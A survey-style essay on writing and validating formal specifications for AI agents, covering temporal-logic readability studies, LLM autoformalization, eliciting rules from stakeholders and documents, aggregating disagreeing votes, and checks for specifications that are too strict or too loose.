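Diagrams help more when they show behaviour than when they redraw the formula. The decision trees in Siu and colleagues' experiment only rearranged the formula's parts, and participants disagreed about whether they were the easiest format or the hardest. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that plots signals and generates examples that fit a formula, so the formula's author can spot unwanted examples and revise it. The researchers used the tool to formalise dangerous driving situations and found it useful even with their background in logic. This is their own account, not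 a controlled trial, but it fits the general pattern that people notice errors more easily in particular cases.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training helps, using a teaching method that makes learners work out examples for themselves. The study asked 55 people whether specifications for a similar game were valid, this time with only two possible answers. Two of the three groups had to produce evidence before answering: three winning routes for "valid", or one losing route for "invalid". For one of those groups, software also checked that each route satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The scoring may have hidden some benefit, since participants with software feedback could give up after three failed attempts and guess, and the researchers counted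 all those guesses as wrong.

A single session is also a weak test of training. In Vinter's studies of Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but didn't make their interpretations correct. This suggests that people can learn the skill, but a company can't expect a compliance officer to spend years on it.

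Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Tempus fugit*. They claim in their subtitle that anyone can understand temporal logic "if they have to save the realm". They describe a browser game in which players cast spells by making temporal formulas true. They argue that anyone who finishes the game has learned some of the logic, but they report no study of what players learn. The game's cards currently don't use "until", the operator that many of Greenman and colleagues' students misread. Bisping and colleagues also say that people would need more than the game to write meaningful formulas of their own.

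A more radical reply is that experts need only judge examples, and software can infer the formula from their verdicts. Greenman and colleagues' results lend this some support. When the 57 students judged whether single traces satisfied a formula, only 64 of their 513 answers contained evidence of a misconception, a far lower error rate than when they wrote formulas themselves. An expert who only judges whether a trace is acceptable doesn't need to read the formula, though somebody has to choose which traces to show.

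The experiments also didn't test the simplest clauses, invariants, which don't depend on the order of events. Kumar and Jha's rule of one current row per customer and the travel agent's spending limit are both invariants. Elicitability is much more plausible for limits, lists of permitted actions and conditions on data than for rules about order and time. A practical language could let experts write the first kind themselves and give them more help with the second.

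### Language models as translators

Language models may offer a way around the problem. The compliance officer could describe a rule in ordinary English and let a model write the formula, a process called autoformalization. The published success rates vary widely with the task:

- Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a system on requirements from 13 domains. Its formulas were logically equivalent to the reference formulas in 27.8% of cases. General-purpose models scored at most 15.4%, but those were models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.
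- *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications. Under the best prompting strategy, 8.6% of runs passed an automatic model checker. The other three strategies scored zero because of file errors, so those zeros reveal little about the models' grasp of logic.
- *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) generated several candidate formulas for each statement about a program and used a further procedure to choose among them. With the better of its two models, it succeeded on 89.7% of its main dataset.

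The last result suggests that models can already handle short statements about code fairly well. They did worse on deliberately wrong statements, apparently because they tended to write assertions that looked valid. Outside bug-finding, the same tendency might lead a model to turn a company's unusual rule into the more usual one.

Somebody still has to notice when the translation is wrong. Quansah and Bonnah's software rejected formulas that were malformed, contradictory or always true, but 71.6% of the faulty translations passed these checks. In a sample of those that passed, 28% confused similar temporal operators, most often by using a weak "until" instead of a strong one. Greenman and colleagues' students had missed the same distinction. No automatic test can confirm that a translation is right, because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points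 out, only the user knows which behaviours the English was supposed to allow.

Language models therefore reduce the need for experts to write formulas, but experts still have to review them. By Greenman and colleagues' figures, this is an improvement, since people made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them. Siu and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their participants, like a reviewer given a finished specification, had to say yes or no, and they tended to say yes. A good model could make this worse, because reviewers who see long runs of correct clauses could stop expecting a bad one. If a model writes 200 clauses and gets 90% right, and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, ten faulty clauses go into force with an expert's approval.

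The model could also explain each formula in English. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) has one model translate the formal text back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. This can expose a discrepancy before human review, but a reviewer who gets only the English version is using the format that Siu and colleagues' participants liked but did no better with. High ratings from reviewers wouldn't show that they can catch errors, either. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications written with a language model about as highly as the reference ones, but these ratings were impressions, and nobody tested whether the students could spot a wrong specification.

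Siu and colleagues suggest that a tool could show the reviewer several specifications, with examples of the behaviour each allows, and ask which is right, instead of asking whether a single specification is valid. A language model makes this easy because it can produce several candidates from the same sentence. For the rule about charges and confirmations, the tool could describe the user who closes the app without booking and ask whether the agent has done anything wrong. The compliance officer can answer that without knowing that there are two kinds of "until".

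## How are specifications elicited from stakeholders?

The compliance officer can settle which "until" she meant by judging a single case, but somebody first has to notice that her sentence has two readings and find a case that separates them. Software can help with both tasks. Other methods start from a company's existing written rules, an expert's reactions to a system's output, or a public consultation.

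### Judging cases where the readings differ

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4], and a program that drops every number that appears more than once returns [1, 3, 4]. Either could be what the user wanted. The two programs return the same result on a list without repeats, so asking the user about such a list would not show which program they want.

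Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which the readings differ. The user describes a function in English. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. The tool runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If n₊ candidates pass a test t and n₋ fail it,

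score(t) = min(n₊, n₋) / max(n₊, n₋).

The score is 1 if the candidates split evenly and 0 if they all agree. The user says whether the proposed output is right, the tool discards the candidates inconsistent with that answer, and the process repeats.

A tool can ask fewer questions if each one splits the remaining readings in half. Suppose a travel company's rule is that the agent must not spend more than $1,000 a day. It is unclear whether a day is a calendar day or the past 24 hours, whether failed charges count, and whether the limit applies to each traveller or to the whole firm, so the rule has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. The tool could describe an agent that charges $800 at 11 p.m. and tries to charge $700 at 8 the next morning. If the officer would block the second charge, she means the past 24 hours, and four readings remain. A question about retrying a failed $600 charge leaves two,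 and a question about two colleagues who each book a $600 hotel leaves one. Three questions are always enough. If each question tested only one reading, the officer might have to answer as many as seven, and would answer 4.4 on average if all eight readings were equally likely.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different version of the assistant. The assistant had five programs, one of them correct, and participants had to identify the correct one or say that there was none. They succeeded 40% of the time when the assistant asked no questions. When they first judged two tests, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When a third version asked them to supply the output instead of judging a proposed one, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly different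 from the rate without questions.

The improvement is large for such a simple method, but part of it comes from having fewer programs to choose from, since correct answers removed one or two of the five. The researchers also told participants what the function should do, so the study measured how well programmers recognise an intention that somebody else has explained to them. A compliance officer who has never considered whether failed charges count might have no intention to recognise, and would have to decide on the spot.

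People find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one, but a proposed answer can mislead them. In one task, the function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it, while half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to accept specifications they should have rejected.

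One wrong answer is enough to discard the correct reading. If the officer answers each question correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, she gets all three right only 73% of the time. Asking three versions of each question and taking the majority answer would raise this to 92%, but she would have to answer nine questions. In practice the gain would be smaller, because someone who misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the others. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

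The questions also can't lead to a reading that the model never generated. In a simulation with a user who always answered correctly, the first program GPT-4-32k offered was right for 67% of the problems in one benchmark without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. At least one of its 100 candidates was correct for 87% of the problems, so yes-or-no questions can't raise the result above that. Newer models would write better candidates but would still have the same kind of limit. For example, if the officer means a day in the traveller's current time zone and none of the eight readings includes time zones, she may answer every question correctly and still get the wrong rule.

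### Extracting rules from existing documents

Most companies already have written rules for their staff, so it is natural to translate those instead of starting again. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service for agents that lets customers write a policy in English and have software convert it into Cedar, AWS's policy language. The main example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* is a sentence that allows the user "refund-agent" to process refunds below $500, which becomes a Cedar rule that checks the username and the amount.

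The guide also lists wordings that customers should avoid. "When the amount is reasonable" gives no number to compare, and "A or B and C" can be grouped in two ways. A third example lets users with a certain permission update insurance coverage, but omits conditions on whether the policy is active and what type of coverage it provides. This example is more worrying because the sentence is clear enough to convert into a rule, but the rule would be too loose, and only somebody who knew the insurance business would notice.

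AWS checks the converted rules with automated reasoning. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this check flags policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or whose conditions can never hold. It could flag a rule that requires a refund to be both below $100 and above $500. But it would accept a rule with a limit of $5,000 where the officer meant $500, because nothing is wrong with the rule's logic. Customers can also choose a setting under which AWS ignores all of the check's findings.

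Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not support these temporal conditions. That analysis is therefore unavailable for rules about order and time, the kind that Greenman and colleagues' participants often misread and miswrote.

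AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how a model translates a whole document into Dogwood. The software first splits the text into separate rules. It sets aside those Dogwood can't express and translates the others, using a list of the agent's tools and their inputs and outputs. A compiler then checks that each rule is well formed and that every name in it exists. If the compiler rejects a rule, the model tries again with the error messages, up to a fixed number of times. The customer receives the finished rules, each beside the sentence it came from, and a list of the sentences the software set aside.

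The second list may be as useful as the first, because it shows which of the company's rules the software won't enforce. In AWS's example of a retail bank, one rule on this list is that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, which sets no condition on any action. Another requires the agent to redact a Social Security number before storing a note. Dogwood can't enforce this because it can permit or deny a call but can't change it, so the travel agent's obligation to strip passport numbers from its queries would also be on the list. Dogwood can't enforce a ban on weekend wire transfers because it can't represent days of the week, or a daily limit across several sessions because it has access to only one session at a time.

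The software sometimes has to choose between interpretations of the rules it does translate. The bank's document caps the money "transferred" over any 12-hour period at $50,000 but doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. The software counted every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap. InfoQ illustrates why with an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

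Counting attempts also has a drawback. If blocked requests count, an agent that asks for $60,000 by mistake can't transfer even $10 for the next 12 hours. AWS's descriptions don't make clear whether this would happen. The guide to authoring Dogwood policies includes denied calls among the attempts. But according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the rule counts an event that is "recorded for each authorized request", and denied requests produce a different event, which suggests that they don't count. A compliance officer comparing the rule with her own sentence would have no reason to suspect that there was a choice about what to count.

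AWS tells customers to review every generated rule themselves. A better design would combine translation with TiCoder's questions. When the model has to choose between attempts and completed transfers, the software could show the officer a case where the choice matters and ask her to judge it.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives specifications from "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend what an agent can do and often include rules in English. VIGIL first builds a vocabulary from the actions, input names and values in the record of the agent's run. A language model then translates the rules using only this vocabulary, and a separate program checks the result. VIGIL reports any rule that it can't connect to the vocabulary as unsupported. This prevents the model from including an action, such as "validate", that the agent's tools never perform.

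VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations in a set of labelled runs and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. Li and colleagues trace false alarms to the translation. In one case, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model dropped "bulk" when translating it, and VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one appointment. The translated rule used only actions that the agent had taken, so checking its vocabulary couldn't reveal the mistake. In these experiments, the model translated the rules afresh for each run, so nobody could approve a translated rule before the agent started work. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translations.

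Extraction also reproduces flaws in the documents. Li and colleagues used VIGIL to check 216 runs of published skills and confirmed 34 violations, some of which they attributed to the documentation. In a Cloudflare skill, an example command broke the skill's own rule on handling secrets. An NVIDIA skill for running jobs on a GPU cluster set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs after failures, and NVIDIA acknowledged the cost as a real concern. Even a perfect translation of that document would have had no retry limit. To detect a similar gap in a set of software-testing skills, Li and colleagues had to take the missing rule from another project's documentation.

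### Revising criteria after seeing outputs

People often discover what they want by looking at what a system does. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to identify up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants marked outputs as good or bad. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several checks for each, and selected the checks that agreed best with each participant's marks.

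The participants' criteria changed as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

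More marking didn't always help. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second. Further marks from the first participant couldn't produce a suitable check, because every check EvalGen had generated was based on the second participant's meaning. Participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the checks agreed with their marks.

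Shankar and colleagues observed that participants needed criteria to mark outputs, but also needed the marking to find their criteria. One participant who marked outputs first found rules missing from the model's instructions, and another wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The study was small and its task was low-stakes, but it is good evidence against expecting stakeholders to write a complete specification in one sitting.

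Adding a clause to a safety rule is very different from loosening one. If an officer reads ten traces and realises she never considered refunds to closed accounts, the new clause improves the specification. If she instead sees that the agent skipped the user's confirmation in three of ten bookings, and decides that only most bookings need confirmation, she may have learned that some confirmations are pointless, or she may have become used to the violations. The two participants with the proper-noun rule also changed it towards what the model was already doing. A company could guard against unjustified loosening by readily accepting new restrictions, and by asking for a written reason and a second opinion before anyone relaxes a clause.

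*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules from examples, argues that discovering criteria is not enough, because the rules must also account for every input. As the examples become more varied, criteria interact and the rules grow more complicated. An officer who adds an exception for closed accounts therefore has to check how it affects the refunds she has already judged.

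People's standards can also keep changing after the specification is finished. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a test of this with a system that generates research ideas. The researchers tuned the system to one wave of human ratings, then had people rate its ideas in a second wave, using a set of control ideas to estimate how far the ratings themselves had shifted. A company could check for this drift after writing a specification by keeping 20 old traces and asking its experts to judge them again every six months. Since the traces stay the same, a different verdict means the experts' standards have changed or their judgements are unreliable.

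### Consulting the public

Companies can also ask people outside the company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants in this project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Software grouped people who voted alike, which produced two groups with different opinions. The organisers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged those that overlapped, and rewrote them as principles for training a model.

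About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic wrote itself. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic then trained a model on each version. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics.

In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible responses to contested requests, and compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and changed some passages where they didn't. The method resembles TiCoder's because participants judged examples instead of principles and didn't need to read the specification. But OpenAI decided which disagreements justified a change, and didn't adopt every proposal.

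Both exercises produced changes to natural-language documents. A principle such as impartiality can guide training, but somebody else would have to turn it into clauses that a program can check, which could introduce any of the errors described above. Selecting statements for broad support also removes questions that divide the public. That is sensible for a list of shared principles, but a bank writing a refund rule has to specify the amount even if its customers disagree about it.

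### Combining stakeholders who disagree

Settling disagreements by voting on each clause separately can produce a contradictory specification, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three people at a bank vote on an agent's refund rules. They all agree that refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval if and only if it is true both that such refunds are high-risk and that high-risk refunds need approval.

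| | Refunds over $500 are high-risk | High-risk refunds need approval | Refunds over $500 need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operations manager | Yes | No | No |
| Customer representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority holds that refunds over $500 are high-risk and that high-risk refunds need approval, but also that refunds over $500 don't need approval. If the bank enters all three decisions into AgentCore, the second becomes a prohibition on unapproved high-risk refunds and the third becomes a permission. Prohibitions override permissions in AgentCore, so the agent will need approval for a $600 refund, although two of the three people voted against requiring it.

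The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that other voting rules have the same problem. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions, count everyone equally and apply the same standard to every statement. No such rule always gives a complete and consistent set of answers when the statements are linked as they are here.

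The case of three voters shows why. If the rule counts everyone equally and treats all statements alike, its verdict on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. When two people accept a statement and one accepts its negation, the rule must adopt exactly one of the two, so it must either always adopt the statement with two supporters or always adopt the statement with one. Adopting the statements with two supporters gives the majority row of the table. Adopting those with one supporter rejects the first two clauses and accepts the third, which contradicts the agreement that the third holds only if both of the others do.

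The bank can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. It could vote on the first two clauses and derive the third, so that large refunds would need approval. Or it could vote only on the third, in which case they wouldn't need approval. The choice of procedure then decides the outcome, which gives considerable power to whoever sets the agenda. Voting only on the third clause also leaves "high-risk" undefined, which matters if other clauses use the term.

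Another option is to require more than two thirds of the votes for each decision. This rule can't produce the contradiction in the table. If over two thirds of voters supported each of the three decisions in the majority row, fewer than a third would oppose each one, so at least one voter would have to support all three. A consistent voter can't do that, because the decisions contradict each other. But the rule may leave questions undecided. With three voters it requires unanimity, and none of the clauses in the table would pass. A gap also affects the running software, because Dogwood denies any action that no rule permits. If the bank adopts no rule on refunds, the agent can't issue any.

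Bargaining takes into account how much people care about each issue, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure. Suppose the operations manager also wants the agent to see customers' full transaction histories, and the compliance officer would rather forbid it. The officer gives 8 points to requiring approval for large refunds and 2 to keeping the histories closed. The manager gives 3 points to refunds without approval and 6 to open histories. If they can't agree, the bank doesn't deploy the agent, and both get zero points.

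If each stakeholder concedes the issue that matters less to them, the agent needs approval for large refunds and can see the histories, and the two stakeholders get 8 and 6 points. The opposite compromise gives them only 2 and 3, and the other two combinations leave one of them with nothing. The standard solution in bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each side would get without an agreement. Here that is the first compromise, with a product of 48.

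The result of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If an older agent would keep running with open histories and no approval rule, the manager would already have all 9 of his points and no reason to compromise. Stakeholders can also exaggerate how much they care. Customers who are absent from the talks count only if somebody represents them. Bargaining may therefore produce a consistent specification that mainly reflects the preferences of those who were already powerful.

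Deliberation is meant to change stakeholders' opinions before they are combined. The customer representative might explain that she was thinking of refunds for double charges, which the bank can confirm from its records. The others might accept an exception for those, and she might then agree that the remaining large refunds are high-risk. To find such misunderstandings, they could judge the same ten refunds separately and discuss only the ones they disagree on.

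Majority voting can give consistent results even if the participants don't fully agree. List later showed that it does so if people can be arranged in a line so that, for every clause, all those who accept it stand on one side and all those who reject it on the other. With an odd number of voters, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. The three people in the table can't be arranged this way. Discussion could change that if they came to see the dispute as a single trade-off, for example between the speed of refunds and the risk of fraud, even if they still disagreed about how to balance the two. It could also reveal a second issue nobody had considered, such as customers' privacy, and make the votes harder to combine.

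## How can one check that a specification says what was meant?

Suppose a bank's stakeholders agree on a refund rule and someone writes it as a formula. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, can compare this formula with other formulas but not with what the stakeholders meant, which isn't recorded anywhere. Lahiri concludes that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. One can therefore either ask a person about particular cases or look for signs of error that can be detected without knowing the intent.

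### Too strict and too loose

Let I be the set of behaviours the stakeholders would accept, and A the set the specification allows. The specification is correct if A = I, too strict if it forbids some behaviour in I, and too loose if it allows some behaviour outside I. It can be both too strict and too loose. Suppose a travel company wants its agent to spend at most $1,000 a day, and an engineer writes a limit of $600 per session. The agent can't buy a $700 flight, which the company would have allowed, but it can spend $1,500 in a day by spending $500 in each of three sessions.

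Researchers usually call a specification without these errors "sound" and "complete", but they use the two terms in opposite senses. Dai and colleagues, in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a specification sound if everything it allows is intended. Lahiri calls it sound if it never rejects correct behaviour. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, use "sufficient" and "necessary" instead.

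| | Not too loose (A ⊆ I) | Not too strict (I ⊆ A) |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Lahiri | complete | sound |
| Acar and Goldweber | sufficient | necessary |

### Testing with altered outputs

One approved example can test both whether a specification rejects correct outputs and whether it accepts wrong ones. The specification should accept the example as it stands and reject it after someone alters the output to make it wrong. The share of altered outputs it rejects measures how tight the specification is.

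Lahiri applies this test to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists, a and b. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". One clause forbade duplicates in the result, and the other was

for every x: x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

For the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the intended output is [2, 3]. The table shows how the specification treats this output and four altered ones, before and after a correction. The correction replaces ⇒ ("only if") with ⇔ ("if and only if") and keeps the clause on duplicates.

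| Output | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (intended) | accepts | accepts |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |

The original clause excludes wrong elements from the result but doesn't require the right ones, so an empty list passes. The original clause rejects two of the four altered outputs, and the corrected version rejects all four. Across the full set of specifications, automated testing also found three that the reviewers had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copy-and-paste errors.

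The score depends on which alterations the tester tries. With only [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3], the faulty specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. Some alterations are also harmless. Both versions accept [3, 2], which is wrong only if the order matters, so a person still has to decide which of the accepted alterations are mistakes.

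The same method should work for agents. Suppose the compliance officer has approved a trace in which the agent finds a hotel, asks for and receives confirmation, and charges $400. A program can delete the confirmation, move it after the charge, repeat the charge, or raise the amount to $4,000. If the specification accepts the trace with the repeated charge, its author may have made the mistake that Greenman and colleagues found in formulas for "exactly once". The officer can catch such a mistake by judging the altered trace, without reading the formula.

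Examples can also be too few to reveal that a specification is too strict. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, started from 155 programming tasks, each with a program assumed to be correct and a condition that had accepted the program's output on every existing test. A model proposed about 100 new inputs for each task. In the 122 tasks where these new tests ran to completion, six conditions rejected an output of the program. Lahiri cautions that some of the new inputs may be ones the program was never meant to handle, so some of the six conditions may not be too strict.

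### Contradictions and vacuous clauses

A solver can find some faults without examples. It can search for a trace that satisfies the whole specification, and if none exists, the specification contradicts itself. For example, a specification might require the agent to get confirmation before every charge, forbid it to message the user during a night flight, and require it to rebook a missed connection immediately. If rebooking costs money and the agent can only get confirmation by message, no trace with a missed connection during a night flight satisfies all three clauses. A solver would find this conflict only if someone had it search for such a trace, because traces without a missed connection can still satisfy the whole specification.

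A clause can also hold vacuously, meaning it is satisfied only because the situation it covers never arises. Suppose a bank requires a supervisor's approval for every payment of type "refund", but its payment tool now records refunds as "credit". The monitor will never report a violation of this rule, and the rule will still compile if "refund" is still a valid type. To find such clauses, the bank can count how often each one applied in its recorded traces and look into any that never applied. It can also replace the requirement with something impossible, such as approval by someone who has left the bank. If the traces still satisfy the altered clause, they provide no evidence that the original works.

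Two readings can also differ on a vacuous case. One of Amazon's safety properties requires all methods (types of request) in a stage of its API Gateway service to have logging enabled. Acar and Goldweber had a model write ten formulas for this sentence. Four accept a stage with no methods, because "all methods have logging" is then trivially true. Three others also require at least one method. According to Acar and Goldweber, Amazon intended the stricter reading, since a stage with no logging configured is a violation.

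Contradictions cause a different problem when a program chooses between formulas. Acar and Goldweber describe a service that receives payment requests from both approved and unapproved network addresses, and a rule that these requests must come only from approved ones. No configuration of the service can satisfy the rule. The rule therefore never admits a violation, and a test that checks only for violations would rate it as perfectly safe. Software can avoid this by first checking that the rule is compatible with the known facts, but Acar and Goldweber's implementation omits that check.

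These checks are cheap and worth running on every specification, but most of the faulty translations in Quansah and Bonnah's experiment passed similar ones.

### Voting, judging and round trips

Since any one model output may be wrong, one can generate many formulas, use a solver to group those that are logically equivalent, and choose one from the largest group. This works when the errors differ from one another, but models often make the same error repeatedly.

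Dai and colleagues give an example from a set of short programming tasks. A function must return the largest position at which a list's element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of the 30 formulas that the model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for this task, five were correct and eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so the vote selects a formula with that mistake. Generating more formulas wouldn't help, because at the same rates 3,000 formulas would contain about 800 with this mistake and 500 correct ones. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1, but a buggy program that stops searching one place too early returns −1, and the winning formula accepts that result.

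A second model can instead judge whether a formula matches the English. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested this on 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of them made wrong by a single change. The best of three small models from 2024 accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of all three rejected only 26.8%. These models had the same bias towards approval as the people in Siu and colleagues' study, though larger, newer models would probably do better.

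Round-trip checks, such as Amster's *claimcheck*, compare the original sentence with an English translation of the formula. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) measure how many words the two texts share, with more weight on rarer words. This is a poor way to compare rules, because "the agent must charge the card" and "the agent must not charge the card" get almost the same score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't test whether the sentence and the formula are equivalent. Their results also give little reason to use it as a filter, because discarding the third of translations that failed the check didn't make the rest more accurate. The system correctly judged whether the conditions could all hold for 94.5% of 2,100 logic puzzles, and for about 94% of the puzzles that passed the check.

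A stricter version translates the English back into a second formula and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. This avoids comparing words, but the model can repeat its first mistake when it translates back. In Clark and Katz's experiments, this check accepted 78% of the wrong formulas on one benchmark of simple sentences. On their own set of longer sentences, it rejected nearly all the wrong formulas but also 99% of the correct ones.

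### Writing the specification in two notations

Dai and colleagues try to make shared errors less likely by having the model write the same specification in two different notations. They call these contrapuntal languages, after musical counterpoint, and their software builds a new pair for each task:

1. The model writes ten formulas for the task in ordinary logic. Some or all of them may be wrong.
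2. A program cuts each formula into fragments in two different ways. Each fragment becomes a single symbol in one of the notations. A solver chooses the cuts so that both notations can express all ten formulas, but no formula has the same structure in both.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each notation.
4. A solver compares specifications across the notations. The software accepts a specification only if an equivalent one exists in the other notation.

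For example, the rule "if a charge exceeds the limit, the user has confirmed it" could take two symbols in one notation, one for "if a charge exceeds the limit, then …" and one for "the user has confirmed it". It could take three in the other notation, with separate symbols for "if … then …", the excess charge and the confirmation. The model then can't translate the rule symbol by symbol and has to work it out again.

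Dai and colleagues tested this on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. They counted an accepted specification as correct if it accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected the outputs of all the buggy programs. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct.

| Tasks and model | Voting | Round trip | Two notations |
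|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 36 | 24 | 44 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 59 | 54 | 68 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 11 | 50 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 44 | 33 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 58 | 41 | 64 |

The method beats voting in every row, and it rarely accepts a specification that is too loose. With Qwen3.6-Flash on LiveCodeBench, every accepted specification that passed all the correct outputs also caught every buggy program. The failures in those rows were specifications that rejected a correct output or that the solver couldn't evaluate in time.

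However, even at the best rate in the table, about three in ten accepted specifications failed. The software also accepted a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Dai and colleagues defend this caution by noting that the ten initial formulas included a correct one for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for 49% of LiveCodeBench tasks, so by this measure it must have been wrong on more than a third of all tasks in that benchmark.

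Using two notations reduced shared errors slightly. When two specifications in ordinary logic were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10% of the time on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each notation, the figures fell to 22% and 6%. The specifications in both notations come from the same ten formulas, and in most cases where the software accepted a wrong specification, none of the ten was right.

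Disagreement between the notations can reveal cases that a task description leaves open. One task asks whether a word or any rotation of it occurs inside another word, but doesn't mention the empty word. In one notation, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for the empty word, while in the other all ten required "true". Voting among ordinary formulas had simply returned "true". A tool that detected the disagreement could ask the user about this case, as TiCoder does with its tests.

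### Choosing a formula that is never too loose

Acar and Goldweber argue that a formula often doesn't have to match the intent exactly. A rule that software will enforce can be too strict but not too loose, because an overly strict rule blocks some legitimate actions but lets no violation through. An assumption that a proof relies on can be too weak but not too strong. The tool contracts of He and colleagues are such assumptions. If a contract guarantees more than the payment tool delivers, a proof based on it can be worthless, while a contract that guarantees too little only makes the proof harder.

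To find a formula that is safe to enforce, their software has a model write about ten candidates and uses a solver to arrange them from strict to loose. It starts at the strict end and asks a language model whether it can move to a looser candidate. If S is the stricter formula and T the looser one, the extra cases that T allows are

E = T and not S

T allows exactly what S allows plus E. If S is safe, T is also safe as long as every case in E satisfies the English sentence, so the language model has to judge only E. In the logging example, S requires at least one method and logging on all of them, T requires only logging on any methods that exist, and E consists of stages with no methods. The software queries the language model on whether such a stage complies, and keeps S if the answer is no.

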